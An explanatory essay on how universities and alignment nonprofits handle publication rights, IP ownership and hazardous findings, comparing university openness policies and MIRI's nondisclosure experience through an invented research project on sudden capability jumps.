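# Publication, ownership and hazardous findings in joint university–nonprofit alignment research

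## What universities and alignment nonprofits each expect

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Part of the field is mathematical theory about what neural networks learn during training and how to predict a network's behavior from its internals. Outside the AI companies, most people who work on this theory belong to universities or small nonprofit research groups, and researchers from the two often write papers together. A joint project has to settle who may publish its results, who owns them, and what happens if someone on the team comes to think a result is dangerous. Universities and nonprofits usually handle all of these questions differently.

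A university grants degrees, employs researchers for long careers and draws its money from tuition, government, endowment and outside research funding. A nonprofit has no shareholders and must spend what it receives on a stated mission. Most research nonprofits in the United States fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which exempts them from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts.

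### Why they work together

The nonprofit Timaeus, which began work in October 2023, took its research agenda from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. The agenda applies singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that uses algebraic geometry to study models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. Melbourne doctoral students were among the first collaborators. The founders' main concern was that the field had too few senior researchers and mentors. They thought waiting for younger members to grow into those roles would take too long, so they planned to bring in established scientists through concrete projects close to the scientists' own mathematics. Timaeus says it has since grown from four people with $145,000 to eight people with about $2.5 million for 2025, and has written a series of papers with Melbourne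 researchers.

Mathematicians have a matching complaint. Murfet and two colleagues, who ran the University of Sydney's 2025 programme *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, observed that many mathematicians want to contribute to the subject but cannot find a way in. A nonprofit can offer them problems, engineers and money at short notice, while the university has people who can prove theorems, students, and a name that referees recognise.

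### What a university promises

The standard American text on academic freedom is an agreement between the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and an association of colleges. The AAUP's *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* (1940) gives teachers "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", provided that they carry out their other duties and reach an understanding with the institution about research they do for money. "Teacher" includes investigators who do no teaching, so the wording would seem to cover a postdoc, a researcher with a recent doctorate on a short contract. Tenure, a permanent post after a probation of at most seven years, protects this freedom by making it hard to dismiss the people who use it. (Timaeus, by contrast, was hiring in early 2026 on hourly contracts, with a start date of "ASAP".)

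The AAUP's wording does not oblige a professor to publish. A mathematician who withholds a proof because she dislikes its uses is exercising the same freedom as one who publishes immediately. Conflict arises when someone else wants to make that choice for her, and universities have turned the principle into rules about which contracts they will sign. Brown University's *Openness in Research Policy* is a fairly strict example, and Stanford has a comparable one. Brown declines classified and secret research, and it refuses money from sponsors who require investigators to get permission before publishing. Its vice-president for research can make exceptions in rare cases, including for technology so sensitive that immediate release would be inappropriate.

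Academics also have career reasons to publish. Under UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual*, reviewers considering a promotion examine all of the candidate's research since the last promotion, and for tenure they may examine the whole career. They look for evidence of continuous work of high quality and significance. They can consider unfinished work, but they will find it hard to judge a result that no outside expert is allowed to read.

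Doctoral students have even less room to withhold findings. The University of California's *Policy on Open Access for Theses and Dissertations* requires every graduate student to submit the final thesis before receiving the degree and to let the university put it in an open repository. Students keep their copyright, as UC Riverside explains in *UC Open Access Policy for Theses and Dissertations*, and may obtain an embargo. But an embargo only delays release, so a student who had to keep a chapter secret permanently would need some other arrangement.

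Universities also own inventions and sell rights to them through technology transfer offices. Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing dates from 1970 and manages over 3,000 active dockets, according to its *About OTL*. Researchers send the office a confidential description of their invention. Its staff then judge the commercial prospects, decide whether to seek a patent and look for a company to license the invention. Inventors, departments and schools share the royalties. American universities have had a strong reason to run such offices since the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980. The University of Utah's *Bayh-Dole Act* explains that universities may keep ownership of what they invent with federal money and are expected to get it into use.

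A patent is a government grant of the right to stop everyone else from making, using or selling an invention. It lasts 20 years in the United States, according to Stanford University's *Inventions, Patents, and Licensing*, and the invention must be new, useful and nonobvious. Copyright arises without an application and covers particular text or code, but not the underlying idea. A licence is the owner's permission for someone else to use the invention or work. The Stanford Office of Technology Licensing often limits its licences to a term of years, a field of use or a part of the world. A free licence, such as those used for open-source software, gives everyone broad permission at no charge.

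### What an alignment nonprofit wants

An alignment nonprofit has to serve its mission and satisfy the donors who fund it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, aims to align future machine learning systems with human interests, and its staff work on formal explanations of what neural networks do. The EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* records that ARC had received more than $260,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022. Philanthropic funders like this one pay for progress on a problem. They have little interest in royalties, and a result is worth less to them if it takes two years to come out.

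Alignment nonprofits tend to publish quickly and informally. For some years ARC pointed readers to its blog. This suited its researchers, who gave up on an algorithm as soon as they could tell a plausible story about how it would eventually fail, and so got through many ideas on paper, most of them too quickly for any journal to keep up. Timaeus described its first four months of joint research with Murfet's group in a post on the Alignment Forum, a public site where alignment researchers publish and criticise each other's work.

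Code is commonly released under a free licence, but a university lawyer should not assume this. The Center for AI Safety, a donor-supported nonprofit in California, claims ownership of everything on its website unless it expressly states otherwise. The terms of use attached to its *Privacy Policy* allow anyone to copy and adapt the material with attribution for not-for-profit or educational purposes, but any other use needs written permission. These terms are much narrower than an open-source licence, though they cover a website, and a software release can carry its own licence.

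A minority of nonprofits hold results back. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley announced that it would make most of its research nondisclosed by default, meaning that results stay internal unless someone explicitly decides to release them. The usual worry is that safety research could produce a capability insight, a finding that also helps somebody make AI systems more powerful. Groups that publish freely have the same worry. Timaeus conceded in its founding announcement that progress in its theory could contribute to faster growth in AI capabilities, and it has continued to publish.

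The broader term is information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises "from the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information", where the information may cause harm directly or "enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes harm from false information, such as a mistaken proof. By including "potential dissemination", it rightly covers unpublished results, since a private code repository can leak.

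Bostrom also distinguished data hazards, where the danger lies in specifics such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is dangerous even without the details. A capable reader can work out the details, and sometimes needs only to learn that a thing can be done. A dangerous theorem would normally be an idea hazard, and releasing only part of it is awkward because the statement alone may reveal most of what matters. Bostrom catalogued harms without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, so a research team cannot decide whether to publish from his categories alone. He also warned that clumsy suppression can backfire, since an adversary who notices the secrecy learns that the idea is valuable.

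### Gifts, grants and contracts

How much say a nonprofit gets over the university research it funds depends largely on whether the money is a gift or a sponsored award. Harvard University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Award Policy* (2011) sets out these usual categories. A donor expects nothing in return for a gift except recognition. The donor may direct the gift to a department or even to one professor, but gives up control of it and cannot reclaim unspent money. A sponsored award pays for a particular research plan, with a budget and an end date. The sponsor receives reports, can usually examine the spending line by line, and typically gets unspent money back.

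Harvard further distinguishes grants from contracts among its sponsored awards. A grant supports a public purpose, and the funder does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. Under a contract, the funder buys property or services for its own benefit or use. A sponsored research agreement is a contract under which an outside body pays a university for specified research, on terms that the university's research office must approve. The University of Illinois System notes that the parties to such contracts define their rights over results, deliverables and publication.

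People use the word "grant" far more loosely than this. Illinois processes a foundation's "grant" as a gift if the intent is philanthropic and the payment meets the university's other criteria. At Harvard, money that looks like a gift would probably count as a sponsored award if the funder must periodically approve the activities it pays for. A nonprofit that wants a continuing say in the research is therefore unlikely to be making a gift, whatever it calls the payment.

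### An invented project

The running example from here on is an invented project at a US university. A tenured mathematics professor works with a doctoral student, who plans to base a thesis on the results, and a postdoc, who is a foreign citizen on a visa. A researcher and a software engineer from an alignment nonprofit join them. The nonprofit pays the postdoc's salary and the computing bill, and the university covers the rest. The nonprofit calls its payment a grant, but the university's research office handles it under a sponsored research agreement because the nonprofit has agreed to a research plan and a budget and its staff are doing part of the work.

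The team wants to know why a neural network sometimes acquires a new ability quite suddenly in the course of training. It produces three things:

- a theorem that gives conditions under which such a jump will happen;
- a code library that estimates, from the internals of a real network, how close the next jump is;
- a set of test cases, which are small trained networks with known behaviour, some of them designed to fool the library.

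The theorem has a clear safety use, because a developer who can predict a jump in ability knows when to stop and examine the model again. Some months into the project, the nonprofit's researcher notices another possible use. A developer who knows what triggers a jump could arrange the training data to bring it on early, reaching the same ability with less computing power. If that is right, the theorem is a capability insight. The professor finds the idea far-fetched. The engineer has no firm opinion about the theorem and would like the library to be public by the end of the month.

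### Two conflicts

The project now has two disputes on its hands, and they are easy to mistake for a single quarrel about openness.

One disagreement is over the library, which the nonprofit's engineer wants to post under a free licence and the university wants to delay. If the university has a patent policy like Stanford's, it takes title to any potentially patentable invention that comes out of the work, regardless of who paid. Stanford applies this policy to outsiders who take part in its research projects as well as to its own employees, unless it grants a waiver. The nonprofit's two staff could therefore owe their inventions to a university that has never employed them. The technology transfer office would also like to see the work before anyone else does, because in most foreign countries an inventor who publishes before filing a patent application loses the right to a patent.

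Stanford lets inventors put an invention in the public domain if they think that is the best way to get it used and no funding agreement forbids it. It also gives research and teaching priority over patents. A team that asks early therefore has a fair chance of getting the free licence it wants.

The theorem is a harder case. Suppose the nonprofit backs its researcher and asks for the right to approve the paper before publication. Brown University would ordinarily refuse that term from any sponsor, and the request would also put the student's thesis in doubt. This time the university is the one that wants openness, and it has a serious argument besides principle. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, the work of a coalition of companies and research groups, treats openness as especially valuable for high-stakes research because other people can then look for ways to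 reduce the harm. Partnership on AI also accepts that some work calls for delayed or partial release. The nonprofit's researcher would reply that a published theorem cannot be taken back if the worry turns out to be correct.

A clause that settles one dispute can make the other worse. The nonprofit might have insisted at the start that both sides publish everything, to keep the library clear of patents. That would create almost exactly the predicament Partnership on AI lists, in which a team discovers halfway through that parts of its work are risky to publish, but its funding depends on publishing all of it. A broad right to withhold results on safety grounds can instead worsen the dispute over ownership. Partnership on AI warns of commercial bodies that protect their intellectual property under the guise of social responsibility, and a university's licensing staff could use a loosely drafted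 safety clause the same way. The parties also have to agree on these terms before anyone has proved the theorem, when the nonprofit's researcher has no particular result to worry about and the engineer has no code to release.

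## What publication terms a university can accept

A university's research office checks a draft agreement against the university's publication policy, usually before the research has produced anything. Most policies allow some prepublication review, a period in which the sponsor may read a manuscript before the authors release it. They rule out most publication restrictions, meaning terms that let someone other than the researchers block a paper, change it or delay it for long. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969) distinguishes acceptable terms from unacceptable ones more precisely than most policies, so teams elsewhere can use it to test a draft. The current text dates from April 2016 and came up for annual review in January 2026, according to Stanford University's *Academic Council Committee on Research*, so anyone relying on the details should check for a newer version.

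### Stanford's test

Stanford will not conduct research that requires secrecy, apart from a few listed exceptions. A project requires secrecy if it has any of these marks:

- Some part of the documents that establish the project is not freely publishable.
- There is a reasonable basis to expect that an outside sponsor will restrict publication of the project's documents for more than 90 days, the time Stanford thinks a sponsor needs to check a paper for its own confidential information.
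- The work needs confidential data so central to it that a member of the group without access could not take a full part in every intellectually significant portion.

The first mark would probably apply to a private side letter. An alignment nonprofit might want to list the kinds of result it considers dangerous, and might reasonably want to keep that list off the internet. But if the list helps to establish the project, Stanford has to be free to publish it.

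The third mark matters if the nonprofit contributes unpublished work. Suppose the professor's theorem builds on an internal result that the nonprofit will share only in confidence. Letting the whole team read it may not help, because the policy's test is whether someone without access *would* be shut out.

Stanford also refuses any contract or grant that limits its freedom to disclose the agreement's existence, the general nature of the research, the outside party's identity, or the results. It makes exceptions for anonymous gifts that do not specify a line of inquiry and for private funders who want anonymity to protect someone's personal privacy. An alignment nonprofit might want anonymity for a reason the privacy exception does not cover. Developers who learn that a safety group is paying for work on sudden jumps in ability may conclude that the topic is worth their own time.

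A contract may delay publication by up to 90 days for patenting or for the sponsor to review and comment on the manuscript. For clinical research at several sites, the delay can last up to 24 months after the last site finishes. For anything else, the Vice Provost and Dean of Research may approve a longer delay if it is in the best interests of the research. The request must give the reason for the delay, name who will have authority over publication decisions, and include terms that let the investigator publish within a defined period "regardless of other considerations".

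The last of these requirements is the hardest for a hazard clause to meet. A long hold may be acceptable if the contract fixes when it ends. A hold that lasts "until the parties agree that the risk has passed" has no fixed end, so the Vice Provost would have no set period to approve.

These rules do stop projects. In *Data use agreements, and university research policies regarding restrictions on publication* (2021), a Stanford researcher says organisations offered to share data early that year, but their publication terms made it necessary to decline more than once. The post quotes a 2020 article in *Science* by Michelle Mello and colleagues, who found that contract negotiators' disputes over publication rights were less common than those over privacy or liability, but serious when they arose. They urged universities to "remain resolute" on publication rights. One of Mello's co-authors,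 David Studdert, was Stanford's Vice Provost and Dean of Research in 2025–26, the official who would decide whether to allow a longer delay.

### Sponsors known to withhold

Stanford University allows a 90-day publication delay only if "no basis exists at the beginning of the project" to expect that the sponsor would try to suppress publication or impose substantive changes.

This condition is awkward for a nonprofit that keeps results nondisclosed by default, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced it would in 2018. The nonprofit's contract might ask only for 90 days' review, but the condition concerns what the sponsor is likely to attempt, and a research officer who has read the announcement has some reason to expect it to seek further restrictions.

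A sponsor can try to suppress a paper without any contractual right to do so, for example by hinting that next year's money depends on it, so the nonprofit would give only a partial answer by replying that the contract gives it no such power. It would do better to reply that the default covers its internal research, and that it chose a university partner for this topic because it is content to see the results published. The agreement should then state that the default does not apply to the joint project, that the nonprofit's comments are advisory, and that nobody at the nonprofit can stop a submission. A 90-day clause would probably not be enough without this statement, but a nonprofit that signed it and had no history of pressuring academic partners could probably meet the condition.

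The ban on imposed changes also affects nonprofits that publish most of their work. A hazard reviewer who finds a problem will often want to cut the part that shows how to exploit a result, and in a mathematics paper that is a substantive change. Under the ban, the reviewer can only suggest the cut.

The condition applies to expectations at the time of signing. In the invented project, the nonprofit's researcher begins to worry only some months later, so the university would have done nothing wrong by signing. Renewing or amending the agreement after that point would be harder to justify, because everyone would then know which paper the nonprofit would like to hold.

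At Stanford University, even a short hazard review by the sponsor will prompt further scrutiny. Staff who use the university's *Openness in Research Checklist* must record whether a draft agreement gives the sponsor prepublication review "for matters other than the inclusion of patent and/or proprietary sponsor information", which would include misuse of a theorem. If it does, they consult the associate vice provost for research policy. The university may still accept the clause, since its policy permits sponsors to comment on manuscripts, but the nonprofit should raise the clause early and explain it.

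The Stanford researcher who declined the data offers gives a reason for this strictness besides academic freedom. If sponsors can choose which findings appear, the published findings are a biased sample. Hazard holds bias the sample in the same way. If a nonprofit had blocked every theorem with a capability use, the remaining papers would make the theory look safer than it is.

### Limits at other universities

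Ninety days is close to a standard limit on publication delays in the United States. It is the usual maximum in the guidelines that Dartmouth adopted in 2018, in the University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* (2022) and in Arizona State University's *Publication* (2004), last revised in March 2025. The University of Texas System's *Publication Clause Checklist for Sponsored Research Agreements and Clinical Trial Agreements* treats 30 to 90 days as reasonable for protecting intellectual property. In its *Academic Policy* (2011), the University of California sets no number but objects to unreasonably long or unlimited delays. In Britain, the University of York usually accepts a delay of three months at most.

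| University | Usual limit | What the delay is for | Route to anything longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | 90 days | Patenting; sponsor's review and comments | Vice Provost, with a defined end |
| Brown University | 90 days | Checking for the provider's confidential information | Vice-President for Research, in exceptional circumstances |
| Dartmouth | 90 days | Patenting; checking for the sponsor's restricted information | Provost, on a review committee's recommendation |
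| University of Oregon | 60 days, or 90 in total with patent screening | Comments and a check for proprietary data (60); intellectual property (90) | Research office for patent delays; usually a mostly faculty committee for other restrictions |
| Arizona State University | 30 days, or 90 in total with a patent filing | Removing confidential information; patenting | Publication waiver |
| University of California | No fixed number | Not specified | Chancellor or equivalent; Office of the President for national security |
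| University of York | 14–30 days' review; delay of up to about 3 months | Removing confidential background material; registering intellectual property | Case by case; may waive publication in consultancy or services |

The purposes in the third column matter more to an alignment project than the numbers do. Patent delays end when someone files the application. A confidentiality check ends when the sponsor has finished looking for its own information in the draft, and Stanford University requires whoever supplied the information to point to the particular sentences. A hazardous theorem, however, is just as hazardous after a 90-day review. A nonprofit worried about misuse can use the review period to try to persuade the authors, but it has no protection once the period ends.

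A hazard review can meet a university's time limit but still be too broad in purpose. Dartmouth permits routine 90-day reviews "solely" for patents or for the sponsor's restricted information. Brown University does not let the information provider use the review to approve a paper or alter its content. A binding 30-day wait for hazard review would seem to need special permission at either university, although a 90-day wait for a patent check at Dartmouth would not.

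Some universities have exceptions that could cover hazardous findings. Dartmouth's committee may recommend a publication restriction for compelling public policy reasons, such as national security or public health and safety. The restriction must go no further than necessary, most of the investigator's research at Dartmouth must be intended for open publication, and nobody may use the restricted project for a thesis. Brown's exception for sensitive technology applies only in areas central to the university's mission. A team whose theorem might speed up the development of dangerous AI systems could argue for either exception, but it would need stronger grounds than a colleague's unease.

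The University of Oregon lists restrictions that its research office can approve quickly, and two of them resemble hazard review. The first protects endangered species, presumably because a published location helps poachers. Such a location is an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, though Oregon does not use the term. The second covers contributions to standardised tests, which lose their value once people have seen the questions. The invented project's test cases have a similar weakness, since a developer who has studied them could train a network to pass them. It is uncertain whether Oregon would count them as a standardised test.

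A third item covers publication control in projects run by a nonprofit "with a clear mission to publish" its contributors' data and work. A nonprofit that withholds work by default could hardly use this item, so its request would go to the faculty committee, which may require that the research benefit the public substantially even with the restriction. The nonprofit would argue that the public benefits *because* of the restriction, but the committee's guidelines do not really cover this argument.

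Oregon's list shows that universities will make new exceptions. When the University of Oregon proposed the revision, it explained that the old policy had kept its researchers out of partnerships with tribes because it did not account for the tribes' rights to control their own resources and languages. None of the seven universities in the table lists hazardous AI findings as a separate ground for restriction, but a faculty that wanted to add that category would have a precedent in Oregon's revision.

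British universities often cite charity law when they resist publication restrictions. The University of Leeds' *Key terms* advises against complete vetoes partly because the university's charitable objectives require it to act for the public benefit, and publication does that. According to Imperial College London's *Key contractual terms*, a severe restriction raises the question of whether the activity counts as research at all. Oregon similarly ties its rules to its tax-exempt status and its duty to serve public over private purposes. This reasoning applies less well to a nonprofit's hold on hazardous findings than to a company hoarding a discovery, because nobody profits from the nonprofit's silence. However, a university cannot easily verify a funder's motives, and it does not have to if it treats every sponsor alike.

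### When researchers choose to withhold

Nearly all of these rules concern what an outside party may impose. A mathematician who chooses to withhold a proof does not meet any of Stanford University's criteria for secrecy if the project's documents are open and she did not rely on confidential data. The University of California's Academic Senate resolved in 1962 that academic appointees have a right to publish their results free from university censorship. Like the AAUP's guarantee, this right does not oblige them to publish.

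Some universities state a preference for making results public. Dartmouth applies its guidelines to all research, funded or not, and holds that results should be accessible to the public. The University of Oregon expects researchers to publish or otherwise disseminate results within a reasonable time. Neither policy includes a procedure for making an unwilling author publish, so these look more like professional expectations than enforceable duties.

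The University of California's regulation on research for outside bodies reserves the right of publication to the university, which may publish the material itself, and requires a report with the essential data and final results. A professor there could decline to write a paper and still have to report the theorem. An administrator seems unlikely to publish a difficult proof over its author's objections, but a team that plans to rely on the author's discretion should know about the rule.

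A researcher's own choice is hardest to tell apart from a sponsor's restriction when she makes a promise in advance. If she agrees to follow whatever the nonprofit's hazard panel decides, she does so freely, but the decision then belongs to the nonprofit, and a research office would be right to treat the promise as a sponsor's restriction. If she promises only to hear the panel before deciding, the choice remains hers. A useful test is whether she could change her mind and publish without breaking an agreement or losing money she was counting on.

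Voluntary withholding works only while every author agrees to it. A professor may be willing to withhold a joint result, but doing so also restricts the postdoc and the student, and she cannot make that choice for them. Researchers at the University of Cambridge who believe that someone is not respecting their right to publish can go to the principal investigator, then to the head of department, and finally file a formal grievance. The University of California's 1962 resolution would probably protect the postdoc, as an academic appointee, but it expressly excludes registered students.

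### Unfunded work and nondisclosure agreements

Working without funding exempts a team from only some of these rules. Two of Stanford University's criteria for secrecy refer to sponsors or sponsoring documents, so they mostly don't apply to unfunded work. The criterion about central confidential data does not depend on funding. Stanford's ban on agreements that restrict disclosure covers contracts as well as grants, so a signed collaboration agreement with no budget would still be covered. The University of Oregon bars its researchers from proprietary research with limited freedom to publish, and this ban is not limited to funded projects.

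The remaining option is an unfunded collaboration with no written restriction, in which colleagues agree informally to be careful about what they publish. University policies mostly don't address such agreements, but nobody can enforce them. If a postdoc decides that a theorem should be public, the nonprofit has no contract to rely on.

A nondisclosure agreement is a contract to keep specified information confidential. Stanford University allows these agreements, but its *Export Controls and Stanford’s Openness in Research Policy* limits them to information "substantially remote from the intellectually significant portions of the research". An agreement to keep a project's main theorem confidential would not qualify. Stanford's openness checklist also lists nondisclosure agreements among the documents staff should screen, so labeling a restriction as one does not exempt it from review.

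Stanford University generally will not sign a nondisclosure agreement. Its *Handle a Non-disclosure Agreement* explains that the university has an open environment and "is not set up to maintain confidentiality". Researchers sign for themselves instead. Stanford's *Export Controls* (2021) warns that agreements drafted by sponsors and third parties often contain terms that violate the university's research policy, and it offers a template that researchers may sign without further review. A professor who signs the nonprofit's own form could be personally bound to confidentiality while her employer expects openness. The University of Leeds, by contrast, strongly recommends nondisclosure agreements before talks with outsiders but tells staff and students not to sign them, because only authorised signatories can bind the university.

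Confidentiality can also restrict researchers more than a ban on publication. The University of Cambridge's *Negotiating terms* notes that researchers under permanent confidentiality cannot discuss their results or refer to them at all. Mathematicians find errors largely by explaining proofs to one another, so this would weaken the checking of proofs as well as harm the researchers. The University of York normally tries to keep the right to discuss a project in internal seminars. Imperial College London prefers to end confidentiality within five years, because longer terms are difficult to manage.

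A nondisclosure agreement is still useful for early conversations, when the nonprofit wants to show the professor unpublished notes before either side commits. The notes should then stay out of the core of the project unless the nonprofit agrees to publish them.

### Three requests in the invented project

Suppose the university in the invented project has a policy like Stanford's, and the nonprofit brings it three draft clauses before anyone has proved the theorem.

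The nonprofit first asks for 30 days to read each manuscript and comment on possible misuse. The university can probably accept this, because the period is well under 90 days, Stanford allows sponsors to comment, and this nonprofit has no record of suppressing papers. Under the checklist, the clause would still go to a senior official. Arizona State University also gives sponsors 30 days, though with confidential information in mind, and the University of Oregon allows 60 days for comments. Where the policy is narrower, as at Dartmouth, the nonprofit could drop the clause and lose little. Its researcher is on the team and will read the draft anyway, so the clause mainly gives the nonprofit's other staff time to read it.

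The 30 days should run from the day the nonprofit receives the draft, and the authors should be free to publish if it does not reply, as at Dartmouth. The clause should also state that the authors make the final decision. If it covers only manuscripts, the engineer could post the code library on the first day, and a library that estimates how close the next jump is may reveal much of the theorem. Extending the clause to code would subject the library to the same review, but would delay its release past the end of the month.

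The second request is for a 12-month hold on any result that the nonprofit's reviewers consider hazardous. This is longer than the ordinary rule allows, so the request would go to the Vice Provost. The fixed limit gives the investigator a definite end date, and the contract can name the people who decide. Justifying the delay is harder, because the Vice Provost must find that it serves the best interests of the research, which is different from avoiding harm to the public. The team could argue that the nonprofit will not take part otherwise, or that a year allows time to check whether the theorem helps developers.

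Staffing is a bigger obstacle. Stanford University forbids faculty to involve students or trainees in a project with an extended publication delay that could hold up a thesis or a trainee's publications, and this project has a doctoral student and a postdoc. The hold would have to exempt their work, which probably includes the theorem, or the two of them would have to work on something else. At Oregon, the request would go to the faculty committee, since the research office can extend delays past 90 days only for intellectual property.

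Once the theorem exists, the professor and her co-authors could agree to hold it back for the same 12 months while colleagues look into the worry, without asking anyone else. But they could also change their minds at any time, so the nonprofit would much prefer the clause.

Finally, the nonprofit asks for a veto with no time limit. Stanford would have to refuse, because the investigator would have no date after which she could publish. Oregon rejects any restriction that gives a sponsor "veto or censorship authority", and the University of California normally refuses to give a funder the final decision on what may be published. By 1970 one of its campuses had accepted a contract that required a project officer at the US Department of the Interior to approve any release of results. The department then refused to let the university release the study. The university's president told the campuses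 that such clauses were unacceptable from any agency, unless there was "a strong overriding reason, acceptable to the University", to withhold the information.

That exception might cover a truly dangerous result, but only if the university finds the reason convincing. Dartmouth's public policy exemption might also cover one, since it has no maximum length. Dartmouth might even accept a veto limited to a narrow class of results if the student wrote a thesis on something else.

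The nonprofit might also seek an indirect veto by supplying a key lemma as confidential information and then objecting to any paper that includes it. Universities largely prevent this. Brown University requires protected information to be background that a research publication does not need, and Stanford would treat a confidential lemma central to the proof as a sign of secrecy.

So the nonprofit can expect the 30 days, and perhaps a promise that the authors will answer its concerns in writing before they submit. After that, the decision rests with the authors, led by a professor who finds the worry far-fetched, and none of these terms requires anyone to investigate whether she is right.

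## Deciding whether a result is too hazardous to publish

The nonprofit's researcher expects developers to use the theorem to reach new abilities with less computing power, and the professor doubts that it would help them. Who is right depends on what strangers do with the theorem over several years, so rereading the proof will not settle the disagreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had the same difficulty with its own theory in 2018, when it decided to keep most of its results private.

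### Why MIRI stopped publishing

MIRI explained the decision in a post signed by Nate Soares, then its executive director. Its researchers were looking for new foundations for AI that would make a system's workings transparent from the start, but they could not tell whether success would also make AI more powerful. Soares used two older pieces of mathematics to show how different the outcomes could be.

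One comparison was with interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. Given the bounds 4 and 9, a square-root routine returns 2 and 3. The method guarantees that rounding errors stay within known limits, but it doesn't make calculations faster, so its discoverer could publish it without speeding up the matrix multiplications that neural networks run on. If alignment theory resembles interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread the theory as widely as possible.

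The other example was probability theory. The people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily, and researchers still use it to think about their algorithms, even though it cannot identify photographs of cats on its own and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. Theory of this sort might raise capabilities years later in ways its discoverers could not foresee. Soares concluded that MIRI should be conservative about releases and might have to delay some for a very long time.

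The comparison explains the worry, but it doesn't show how often a theory turns out like the second case. Probability theory is also an odd example of something to suppress, given how much medicine and engineering depend on it. Soares himself thought the danger was smaller if powerful AI is close, because abstract theory would then have little time to influence how developers build it. The invented theorem, however, is closer to practice than most of MIRI's work was, because it describes networks that developers already train. If it can be used to improve capabilities, somebody could find out how within months.

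MIRI also had reasons other than danger for keeping results private. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas they had not yet checked for capability uses, and checking took effort. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The new policy let them have an idea first and ask later whether it was safe to distribute. Soares also thought the early results were too confused to be much use to outsiders. He compared them with Michael Faraday's laboratory notes of his intuitions about electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations. A joint team can get most of these benefits by using a private channel and waiting a few months before writing anything up, without any rule about what happens to the results afterwards.

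MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get criticism from visitors, and persuade donors to fund work they couldn't see. It also expected to work less with outsiders who cared about the same problems, which Soares called "a real cost and not worth dismissing". He invited such people to get in touch or consider joining the staff, though a tenured mathematician is unlikely to join.

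### What came of the policy

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* reported that MIRI was the first prominent group to stop openly publishing all of its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios the step was useful if only because it would generate data about its consequences.

MIRI soon agreed to an exception. Evan Hubinger, who was moving there from an internship at OpenAI, wanted to keep collaborating with researchers at other institutions and thought he had to share his work to do so. He and MIRI agreed that his research would stay public by default. He would look for possible harms before releasing anything and try to publish whatever he did not believe posed a meaningful risk. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) lists the work that followed that year, including his comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI and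 write-ups by two people he had begun to mentor. A nonprofit that keeps research private by default could exempt a joint project in the same way. Hubinger's exception covered a whole research agenda, and he had it before he started, so nobody had to negotiate over each paper.

The undisclosed work did less well. Soares wrote in the same 2020 update that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope left in it to make it their main effort. He was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and outsiders could hardly help him decide because they had never seen the work. The expected difficulty in raising money had not appeared, however, and donors gave MIRI more than $6 million that year.

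By 2024 MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion said the research push of 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The same employee thought that MIRI's earlier work on the foundations of agency, much of it public, had become basic to how the field discusses the subject. The contrast is weak evidence against secrecy, because the hidden research of 2020 and 2021 may have been on the wrong track. Open projects fail too, though other people can at least see where they went wrong.

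Yudkowsky and Soares now want governments to restrict research, and the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, carries a draft treaty. Under Article VIII, an international body would classify some research as controlled, which countries would have to monitor, or banned, which nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish. The article covers improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that make AI development more efficient. A theorem that let developers reach an ability with less computing power could be covered, whatever its intended purpose. No such treaty is in force, so a project team still has to decide for itself whether a result is too hazardous to publish.

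### The case for publishing

If a team withholds a theorem, the people most likely to find a mistake in it cannot check it. Mistakes are fairly common in interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, where methods can produce plausible explanations even of spurious patterns. If the hypothetical project gave its code library privately to a developer, the developer would have to rely on the team's claim that it worked.

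The evidence that interpretability research speeds up capabilities is thin. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) collected arguments and opinions about work that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside a neural network. Its two authors knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable. They thought most capability advances until then had come from broad insights combined with trial and error. However, they found two capability papers whose authors confirmed that interpretability research at Anthropic had been a core motivation.

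One reason for the 2023 post was the alarm over *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, a paper on a new network architecture that drew on interpretability findings. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concluded that the architecture would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, but still treated the case as a sign that better understanding leads to better capabilities, and as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. That seems a lot to infer from a paper with little expected effect, and a commenter who had taken part in the original discussion thought the case should hardly change anyone's mind.

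Before MIRI released logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, it worried at length about whether the theory was dangerous. The theory turned out to be harmless, and in 2018 Soares observed that machine-learning researchers were not using it.

A clean record may only mean that the field is not yet very good. The 2023 post predicted that an interpretability tool's capability uses would grow along with its safety uses. It also predicted that a few findings would account for most of the harm and most of the benefit, so a group that has safely published five minor results has learned little about the risk of publishing a sixth, major one. The record is also less clean if it includes looser kinds of analysis. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, says that sustained study of attention, the mechanism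 by which language models relate words to one another, has already led to numerous fundamental improvements. The essay treats this as a success and urges researchers to look for more ways to turn analysis into improvements. A university group could easily hold that view while its nonprofit partner regards the same improvements as the danger.

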